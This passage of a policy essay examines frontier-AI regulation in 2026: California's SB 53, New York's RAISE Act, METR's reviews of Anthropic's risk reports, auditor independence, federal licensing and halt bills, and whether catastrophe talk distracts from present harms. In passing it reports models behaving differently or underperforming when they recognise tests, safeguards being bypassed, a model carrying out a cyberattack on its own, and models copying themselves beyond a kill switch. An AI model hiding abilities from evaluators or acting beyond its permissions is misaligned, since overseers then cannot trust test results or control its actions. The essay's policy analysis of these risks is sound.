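If the employee sues over a dismissal, she has to show that her report probably contributed to it. The developer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This high standard helps her because the developer holds most of the records.

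The law's main weakness is that it protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and overhears that colleagues ignored a test result may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a violation of the law, but serious dangers can arise without anyone breaking the law. Outside testers aren't employees, so they seem to be unprotected too.

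MultiState notes that New York dropped whistleblower protection from its act. Under the European code, developers should not retaliate against staff who go to the authorities with concerns about systemic risk, and the EU's general whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act.

### Enforcement in California

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and he needs staff who can tell whether a developer's claims make sense. In February 2026, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. The programme's most prominent target at the time was a present harm, the sexually explicit images that xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced of people without their consent. Bonta had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over them. News coverage up to July 2026 doesn't seem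 to mention any penalty under SB 53.

The public can't see the incident reports, because the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act. From 2027 the state must publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents and of employees' reports. A low incident count in the first summary could mean that developers had few incidents, that they noticed few, or that few met the law's narrow definition.

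### What METR found at Anthropic

Better evidence on outside checks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study it ran of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk reports.

Some of those reviews concern automated research, in which AI develops better AI. The fear is that this could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR then wrote an updated review that considered planned changes to the report. The outside check worked because the reviewers found a weak argument and the developer had a chance to fix it.

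Anthropic published its next risk report in August. In the public version, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also said a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

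The public sentence was consistent with that calculation, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it still gave readers the wrong impression. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk as well as false ones, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A prosecutor would struggle to build a case on a gap of 0.03. Only a reviewer who had read both versions noticed the problem.

Despite the understatement, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company is supposed to start preparing for more serious danger.

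METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it studied how fast the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3 times nor 3 times would have surprised its researchers. Brinsa notes that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given access to them.

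METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore can't check that evidence, and METR thought they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

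Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence has some merit, because publishing methods for faster AI development could itself increase the risk. But this only justifies keeping the evidence from rivals, since a government office could read it in confidence. The European code already handles model reports this way, whereas SB 53 only requires the developer to retain the full text.

METR did not publish its verdict on the models of 15 July until 5 November, sixteen weeks later. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in about 32 weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complained that even the one-month lag before the August report now seemed long.

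Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that the company could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, Anthropic could edit METR's draft summary, and METR approved the final text.

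Nothing in these cases suggests that Anthropic suppressed a criticism. But a veto can influence reviewers even if the company never uses it, because they know the company decides whether to invite them back. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. METR's criticisms don't show that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, because reviewers can't compare the private and public reports of a developer that keeps them out.

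### What a passed test is worth

Even reviewers with full access depend on tests, and the strongest models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure well. METR often measures a model by its time horizon, meaning how long a human would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research can no longer distinguish between models because the models score too high, ai.rud.is reports.

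The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR considered the risk low but worried that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the evidence.

Suppose one new model in ten has a certain dangerous ability, and a test catches 80% of those models with no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models often recognise the test and underperform, so that it catches only 30% of them, a model that passes has about a 7% chance of being dangerous, not much lower than the 10% chance before testing. A pass looks the same in both cases, so the public learns little from a transparency report that records one unless the report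 also explains how thoroughly the testers checked for hidden abilities.

Developers can partly make up for the limits of testing before release by monitoring models in real work, where there are fewer signs of a test. But they get these results only after people have started using the model. For abilities like making a virus, a single success in real use could cause a disaster.

### Who hires the auditor

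In an independent audit, a body the developer does not control checks the developer's safety claims. SB 53 doesn't require one, and MultiState reports that New York removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before it became law.

California enacted two laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026. Two bills introduced there in 2025 show two approaches. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would have made a certificate worth paying for, but developers would also have looked for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state, which would have taken complaints about them. Registration makes it easier to expose a bad auditor, but it doesn't change who hires auditors. Legislators often rewrite bills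 heavily, so these early drafts are a poor guide to what auditors in California must do now.

The nearest deadline is a voluntary federal one, 31 December 2026. On 3 December, Trump's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the six companies that had signed the White House's AI accord in September. Each promised to set up its own team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor by the deadline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also announce by then a plan for internal controls meant to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. No date has been set for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

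The order of the deadlines is odd. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so an auditor hired in December may have no standards to audit against for a month. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January, perhaps before the auditor has found anything. Controls on computer access also address only some catastrophes, and would do little to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a virus to anyone who asks.

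Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors. An auditor with six possible customers has reason to avoid upsetting any of them, and a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next year. METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its November assessment. It still needs the developer's permission for access. A nonprofit would also struggle to spend eleven weeks at every developer each time a new model was ready.

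Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which required independent directors to choose the auditor and created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. AI developers could quickly give independent directors the same role, since the accord already envisages independent board committees. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, which had the power to request an outside review of the August risk report but, according to thezvi, hadn't done so.

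Someone would still have to inspect the auditors. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Such a body would have the technical knowledge that officials lack, but the companies it judged would fund it and could press it to set standards they already meet.

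New York will make large developers fund an overseer they don't choose, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They will pay through assessments, so they can't cut off the office's income when they dislike its conclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's powers to write and enforce rules as broad. An office like this could choose an auditor for each developer and bill the developer, but New York would first have to restore the audit requirement it dropped.

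## Government power to stop a dangerous model

When an auditor finds that a model can guide a novice through making a virus, someone still has to fix the model or keep it off the market. The developer will often do so, since it doesn't want to cause a pandemic. But it may not act if it doubts the result or believes that a rival is about to release something just as dangerous.

The value of a government power to stop dangerous models depends on how often developers would release a model after a bad test result, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Suppose tests catch 80% of dangerous models and developers hold back three-quarters of the ones caught, so 60% of dangerous models never reach the public. Better tests that caught 90% would raise that figure to 67.5%, while a regulator who could stop every model that failed the existing tests would raise it to 80%. If developers already held back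 99% of the models that failed, the regulator's power would add less than one percentage point. California and New York rely mostly on disclosure rather than a power to stop models.

### From corrections to bans

The mildest power is to order a developer to correct a fault. A regulator might give the developer two weeks to repair a filter while the model stays on sale. This works when somebody knows how to repair the fault, but it is little use against a model that hides its abilities during tests.

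In an emergency halt, the government orders a developer to stop selling, using or training a model for a limited time. A developer can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model whose weights others have copied. Officials also have to notice the danger before they can order a halt.

Licensing requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so a model stays unreleased if officials do nothing. Suppose developers finish 20 frontier models in a year and the agency has enough staff to examine eight. The other 12 would have to wait under licensing, but would go on sale unexamined if the agency could only order halts. An understaffed agency therefore causes too much delay under licensing and lets through too much risk when it can only order halts.

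A licence to release a model doesn't restrict how the developer uses it before release, when it may already be helping to build its successor. To cover that period, the regulator could limit the pace of development by capping how fast a developer's models improve or how fast it adds computing power. Computing power is easier to check, but models can still improve faster than the cap intends if methods get better. Suppose a developer may double its computing power each year, and better methods double what it gets from each unit. Its effective computing power then quadruples. If AI takes over the research and methods improve fourfold, effective computing power grows eightfold without breaking the cap.

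The most drastic power is a ban on training models above a certain level. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. Amodei has a financial interest in rejecting a ban, but speed limits would restrict his own company too.

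### Three bills in Congress

Each of the three serious proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act that she and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed in July. Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released their draft of the SAFE AI Act a day earlier. Maloy is the only Republican formally behind any of the three. Hashim and colleagues describe these main differences:

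| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Requirement before release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Limits on pace | No | No | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

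The July version of FRONTIER details how an emergency halt could work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would have required the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation and let it see unredacted records at any time. This requirement would have applied to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years.

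The verifier would have judged whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like any other benefit-cost test, this one depends on disputed probabilities. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model has a 0.5% or a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If the model brings $10 billion of benefits, it passes at 0.5% and fails at 2%.

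A verifier who found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have had 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then appeal to the federal courts. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, which is about 18% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Wilful violations would also be crimes.

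The bill defined an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". That definition clearly covers a model that is already breaking into power companies, but it may not cover one with a 1% chance per year of helping someone start a pandemic, although the second model's expected harm could be far larger.

The July version would also have barred states from adding their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors aimed that clause at laws like SB 53. The revised version allows stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this change, which all three proposals share, a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

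MONITOR is a licensing bill, so officials could keep a model off the market without first finding that an emergency exists. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that one of the most promising ideas was to require all AI companies by law to have truly independent monitors inside them.

SAFE AI would give the government the most power to stop a dangerous model. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully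 automated AI research. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

The sponsors promise "due process" for developers, and Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as targeted at "serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the draft's other measures would begin 18 months after passage, or in December 2028 if Congress passed the bill in June 2027. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic this autumn, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to. A new regulator inevitably needs some time to hire people and write standards. The July version of FRONTIER, which asked for less, gave officials 180 days to write its main rules.

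A narrower bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill's introduction to a cyberattack that an OpenAI model carried out on its own. Such a switch works only on copies the developer runs, so a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers would keep running.

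LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the July bill in a House committee, where it has been since it was introduced. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one, which Democrats will control.

### The order of June 2026

The federal government has already forced a company to withdraw two frontier models, and it didn't need any of these bills to do it.

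On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for security assessments of frontier models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. The letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers had found ways to bypass their safety guardrails. Mills describes it as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July.

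OpenAI also delayed the general release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. It first gave access to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with officials. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes Sam Altman publicly calling this "bad news" and notes that the administration approved a broad launch in July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

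The June order is evidence that the government can get a frontier model off the market and that a large developer will comply. Anthropic's customers lost access for less than three weeks. The episode is encouraging for someone who worries mainly about slow officials.

But the public learned very little from it. The department can send a letter to one company without publishing a rule, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. The department didn't have to treat a rival the same way, even if the rival's guardrails were just as easy to bypass. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were still withholding the details of the voluntary framework. A developer that wants to comply therefore has to guess what would satisfy them.

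If the July version of FRONTIER had been law and the danger had counted as imminent, the commerce secretary would have had to state the basis for the order, list the conditions for lifting it and send it to Congress. Anthropic could have made the secretary defend the order at a hearing. Other developers might have learned which weaknesses to fix. The bill would also have made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophe, so the department couldn't have used an export letter to avoid the hearing.

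Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model. They exist to keep technology away from foreigners, so they don't obviously cover an American criminal using a chatbot in Ohio, or a model that an American company uses only internally.

### Delay, abuse, expertise and foreign rivals

Stopping a model delays whatever good it would do. Suppose 20 frontier models are released each year, and each is worth $10 billion a year more to its users than the model it replaces. If licensing required a 30-day review of every model, the delay would cost users about $0.8 billion per model, or $16 billion in all. Licensing would pay for itself only if it prevented a $100 billion disaster about once every six years. If officials could instead order emergency halts, and delayed only two models a year for 30 days each, preventing one such disaster every 61 years would be enough. That is a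 good argument for starting with emergency halts. The argument is weaker if officials often miss dangers that a compulsory review would catch. It is also weaker if the disasters are larger, because licensing would break even by preventing one $1 trillion disaster every 61 years.

Stopping a dangerous model can also reduce safety in some ways, because a model that can find flaws in a power company's software could help the company find them. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 suggests a compromise, which is to give defenders access to a model some weeks before everyone else.

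People who distrust government worry more about abuse. A president who could withhold approval might use that power to punish a company that had criticised him or reward one that had donated. Established developers could also press for rules that newer ones can't afford to follow. These risks are serious, but refusing to pass a statute doesn't remove them, because the June order shows that the executive branch can already stop a release. A statute would set published limits on that power, which it otherwise lacks.

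Limits on this power can also go too far. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model threatened harm above the thresholds in SB 53, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. However, the July version of FRONTIER used almost the same thresholds, so the thresholds alone can't explain why the draft would be weaker.

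Critics also doubt that officials know enough to use the power well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in a blueprint for federal rules, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods "that do not yet exist". Much in the three bills also depends on such methods. An official can't sensibly enforce a standard for loss of control if nobody can measure how likely it is.

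FRONTIER and MONITOR deal with this partly by using independent organisations, which can pay more than the government does. But under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer hired its own verifier, and the bill's drafters were worried enough about this to ask for a yearly report on whether verifiers were staying independent of the industry. SAFE AI would put the expertise inside the government. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that this is feasible, since it builds some of the most demanding hacking tests published. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that also proposes a federal role in testing.

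Foreign competition is a weaker objection to licensing than to limits on pace. Suppose the leading American developer is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival. A one-month review would delay a release, but the company's researchers would keep working, so its research lead would still be six months. A law that halved the pace of American research would erase that lead in a year. Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. He welcomes the hotline that the White House has set up with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. If talks failed, a pace limit would have to be loose or temporary.

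Some people in the AI industry support limits on the pace of development. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response. The Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research. This is a weaker measure than a limit on pace, but it probably has to come first, because regulators need to measure that ability before they can enforce a limit on it.

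### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should instead concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. They expect attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands to fail, because the knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. They also think such attempts create new dangers, because if everyone depends on two or three licensed models, a flaw in one affects everyone.

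Resilience means defending the places where an attack would do damage. A request to a model for a persuasive email usually looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can see that the same message went to 10,000 strangers. Similarly, a company that makes synthetic DNA can check its orders for dangerous sequences whichever model the customer used, including foreign models and models with no safeguards, which an American licence does nothing about.

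I think this is a convincing reason to spend more on defences, but a much weaker reason to do without a power to halt. Defences take time to build, and a halt can provide some of that time. Suppose a new model can break into 1,000 power companies, and the companies repair a tenth of their remaining weaknesses each week. About half the weaknesses would remain after 45 days, the length of a provisional order under the July version of FRONTIER. After another 90 days under a final order, about 13% would remain. Without the halt, attackers would have the model while all 1,000 companies were exposed.

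The example assumes that defenders can find and fix the flaws while the model is off the market, which probably means giving them access to it. It also assumes that no equally capable model is available elsewhere. If a foreign developer published one a week later, the halt would have given defenders only a week. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger the faster dangerous abilities spread.

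Defences are much easier to imagine against some disasters than others. Banks can refund stolen money, and hospitals can keep paper records in case their computers fail. It is harder to say how a society could withstand an engineered disease that spread before anyone had a vaccine, or an AI system that had taken control of the defences. Someone who takes those dangers seriously will want a way to stop a dangerous model before it causes such a disaster.

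### What RAND's experts expected

A panel convened by the research organisation RAND was sceptical of compulsory measures. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports how 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure that might make an AI catastrophe less likely. The panel answered in three rounds in January and February 2025, and RAND published the results in March 2026.

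The experts rated incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, as the most promising measures. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what as the least promising. They thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely in the next five to ten years, and by the final round they had become more doubtful that most options were feasible. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on states and on voluntary efforts.

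That forecast was fairly accurate for the following year and a half. California and New York passed laws, developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and Congress has still not passed a comprehensive law.

But the politics have changed a lot since the panel met. After the incidents of summer 2026, ARI and its allies told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Three current bills would let officials block a model, and the administration has already blocked one without new legislation. A panel that met today would probably rate compulsory measures as more feasible.

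The panel might not rate mandatory standards as more desirable. People who opposed them in 2025 because Congress would never pass them have a reason to reconsider, but those who expected officials to choose bad standards have less reason, since the necessary tests still don't exist. The panel was also small, and it judged how promising each measure seemed, not how much risk the measure would remove.

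The two measures the experts liked best would also make an emergency halt more useful. Officials can't stop a dangerous model unless they know it is dangerous, and researchers who fear a lawsuit may not tell them. The study suggests legally protecting researchers who look for flaws, and Congress could add that protection to any of the three bills.

### Whether states should wait for Congress

Some people who want rules against AI catastrophe still oppose state bills because they would prefer a single, better federal law. In February 2024, for example, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, warned in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* that California's SB 1047 could set a precedent for fragmented safety rules across the country.

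While New York's RAISE Act was waiting for the governor's signature, the law professor Peter Salib responded to objections from Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). They had complained that terms like "unreasonable" risk were vague, that state officials lacked resources, and that compliance would burden small companies more than large ones. Salib accepts much of this but thinks it applies to nearly every law. He argues that a critic who rejects a particular bill should be able to describe a better one and give some reason to expect Congress to pass it.

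Salib is sceptical of most AI regulation, but he defends these bills, partly because they required so little. RAISE, as it then stood, applied to companies that spent at least $100 million on training, and it let them choose their own precautions. He also points out that a first state law can't create a patchwork of conflicting laws, because there are no others yet. Other states could copy it, and if they passed clumsy or conflicting laws instead, Congress could override them then.

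Events have mostly supported him on copying. The final RAISE Act uses nearly the same definition of catastrophe as California's SB 53, and so did the July version of FRONTIER, according to the bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A state law therefore supplied some of the wording for federal legislation.

He was too pessimistic about Washington's interest in AI safety. In June 2025 he expected no federal action any time soon because the Trump administration was openly hostile to it, but within 18 months the administration had stopped two models and both parties had proposed federal rules. Still, a state that had waited for a federal statute would not yet have one, and most of SAFE AI's protections would take effect 18 months after it passed.

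His argument works best for light laws like SB 53 and would be much weaker for a state licence. Ten states can ask for the same safety report without much trouble, but if ten states each had to approve a model, any one could hold up a national release. If each had an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refused would be about 40%. The federal government is therefore a better place for a power to block releases, even if states were right to go first on disclosure.

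## Whether laws on catastrophe come at the expense of present harms

Some critics would object to a law on AI catastrophe even if it worked well and the right level of government had passed it, because they think focusing on catastrophe comes at the expense of people AI already harms. This objection combines three claims that need different evidence: that talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms, that it diverts money and official attention from them, and that it helps companies avoid regulation.

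After Geoffrey Hinton publicly warned about AI in May 2023, the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) came close to the first claim when they asked readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and focus on today's problems. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, made the second claim that October. She said that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

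The best-known statement of the third claim is a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also made the first claim, comparing the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand.

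In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. In 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle Challenger fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price thinks *Nature* could not have had enough expertise to dismiss a threat to eight billion people so confidently. This answers the editorial's scorn for existential risk well, but it doesn't settle whether the subject is a distraction, because a risk can deserve attention and still draw it away from something else.

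### What people think after reading about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the first claim between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

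One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome is within ten years and how significant it would be.

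The existential headlines did affect people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes that Hoes and Gilardi found in those ratings:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
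| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. The adjustment is needed because the experiments tested 69 hypotheses, and about three of them would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

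Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the critics expect. It is the largest change in the table, and its p-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the third study, which was larger and used the same question, found no drop. The experiments therefore give no consistent sign of distraction, though they can't rule out a small effect on how serious people think present harms are.

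Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, since existential harms could end humanity, so the impact question may not have measured what it was meant to.

Even a perfect survey of the public couldn't show what legislatures do. Participants read five headlines once, while a legislator may hear from the same lobbyists for years. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, but a legislature has limited time. Suppose a committee holds 20 days of hearings on AI a year and spends two of them on catastrophe. If it raises that to eight, the time left for present harms falls from 18 days to 12, even if no member cares about them any less. But if alarm about catastrophe persuades the committee to hold 30 days of hearings, with eight on catastrophe,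 present harms get 22 days.

### Grants, budgets and bills

Foundations kept funding groups that work on present harms after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news in spring 2023. The Ford Foundation, which in 2021 had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, gave it $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Ford also gave $1.1 million over two years to Timnit Gebru's research institute, which had received $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but they didn't set a deadline.

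People also searched Google for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" more often after that spring than before it. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit the following month fits the critics' claim better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

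None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Interest in AI was growing fast overall, so the Algorithmic Justice League might have received even more without it. Foundations can also take a year or more to change their priorities, so these figures, all from 2023, may be too early to show a shift.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely on safety, which includes the control of advanced AI, 2,959 as purely on ethics, which includes bias and fairness, and 609 as a mix of the two. Safety research hasn't driven ethics research out of these conferences, though six-year totals can't show whether one is now growing at the other's expense.

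Roytburg and Miller are more worried about the gap between the fields. About 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, and they think this separation leads policymakers to treat the two kinds of risk as competing priorities. But the gap may be narrower than this, because about half of authors with at least two papers had published work that touched on both subjects.

Public budgets are harder to compare. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, gets $15 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on a bill she drafted in June. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which works mainly on security and frontier models. That large increase would take money from work on present harms only if Congress funded it by cutting, say, the enforcement of civil rights or consumer law.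 The summary of the draft lists no such cut.

The record on legislation is mixed. California enacted SB 53 and, a year later, new protections for workers. According to *The Framework Newsletter 05.12.2026* (2026), Connecticut's comprehensive AI bill was on its way to the governor in May 2026, the same week as an all-of-government response to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Colorado retreated from its rules that month, but their opponents had objections unrelated to extinction risk and would probably have fought them anyway.

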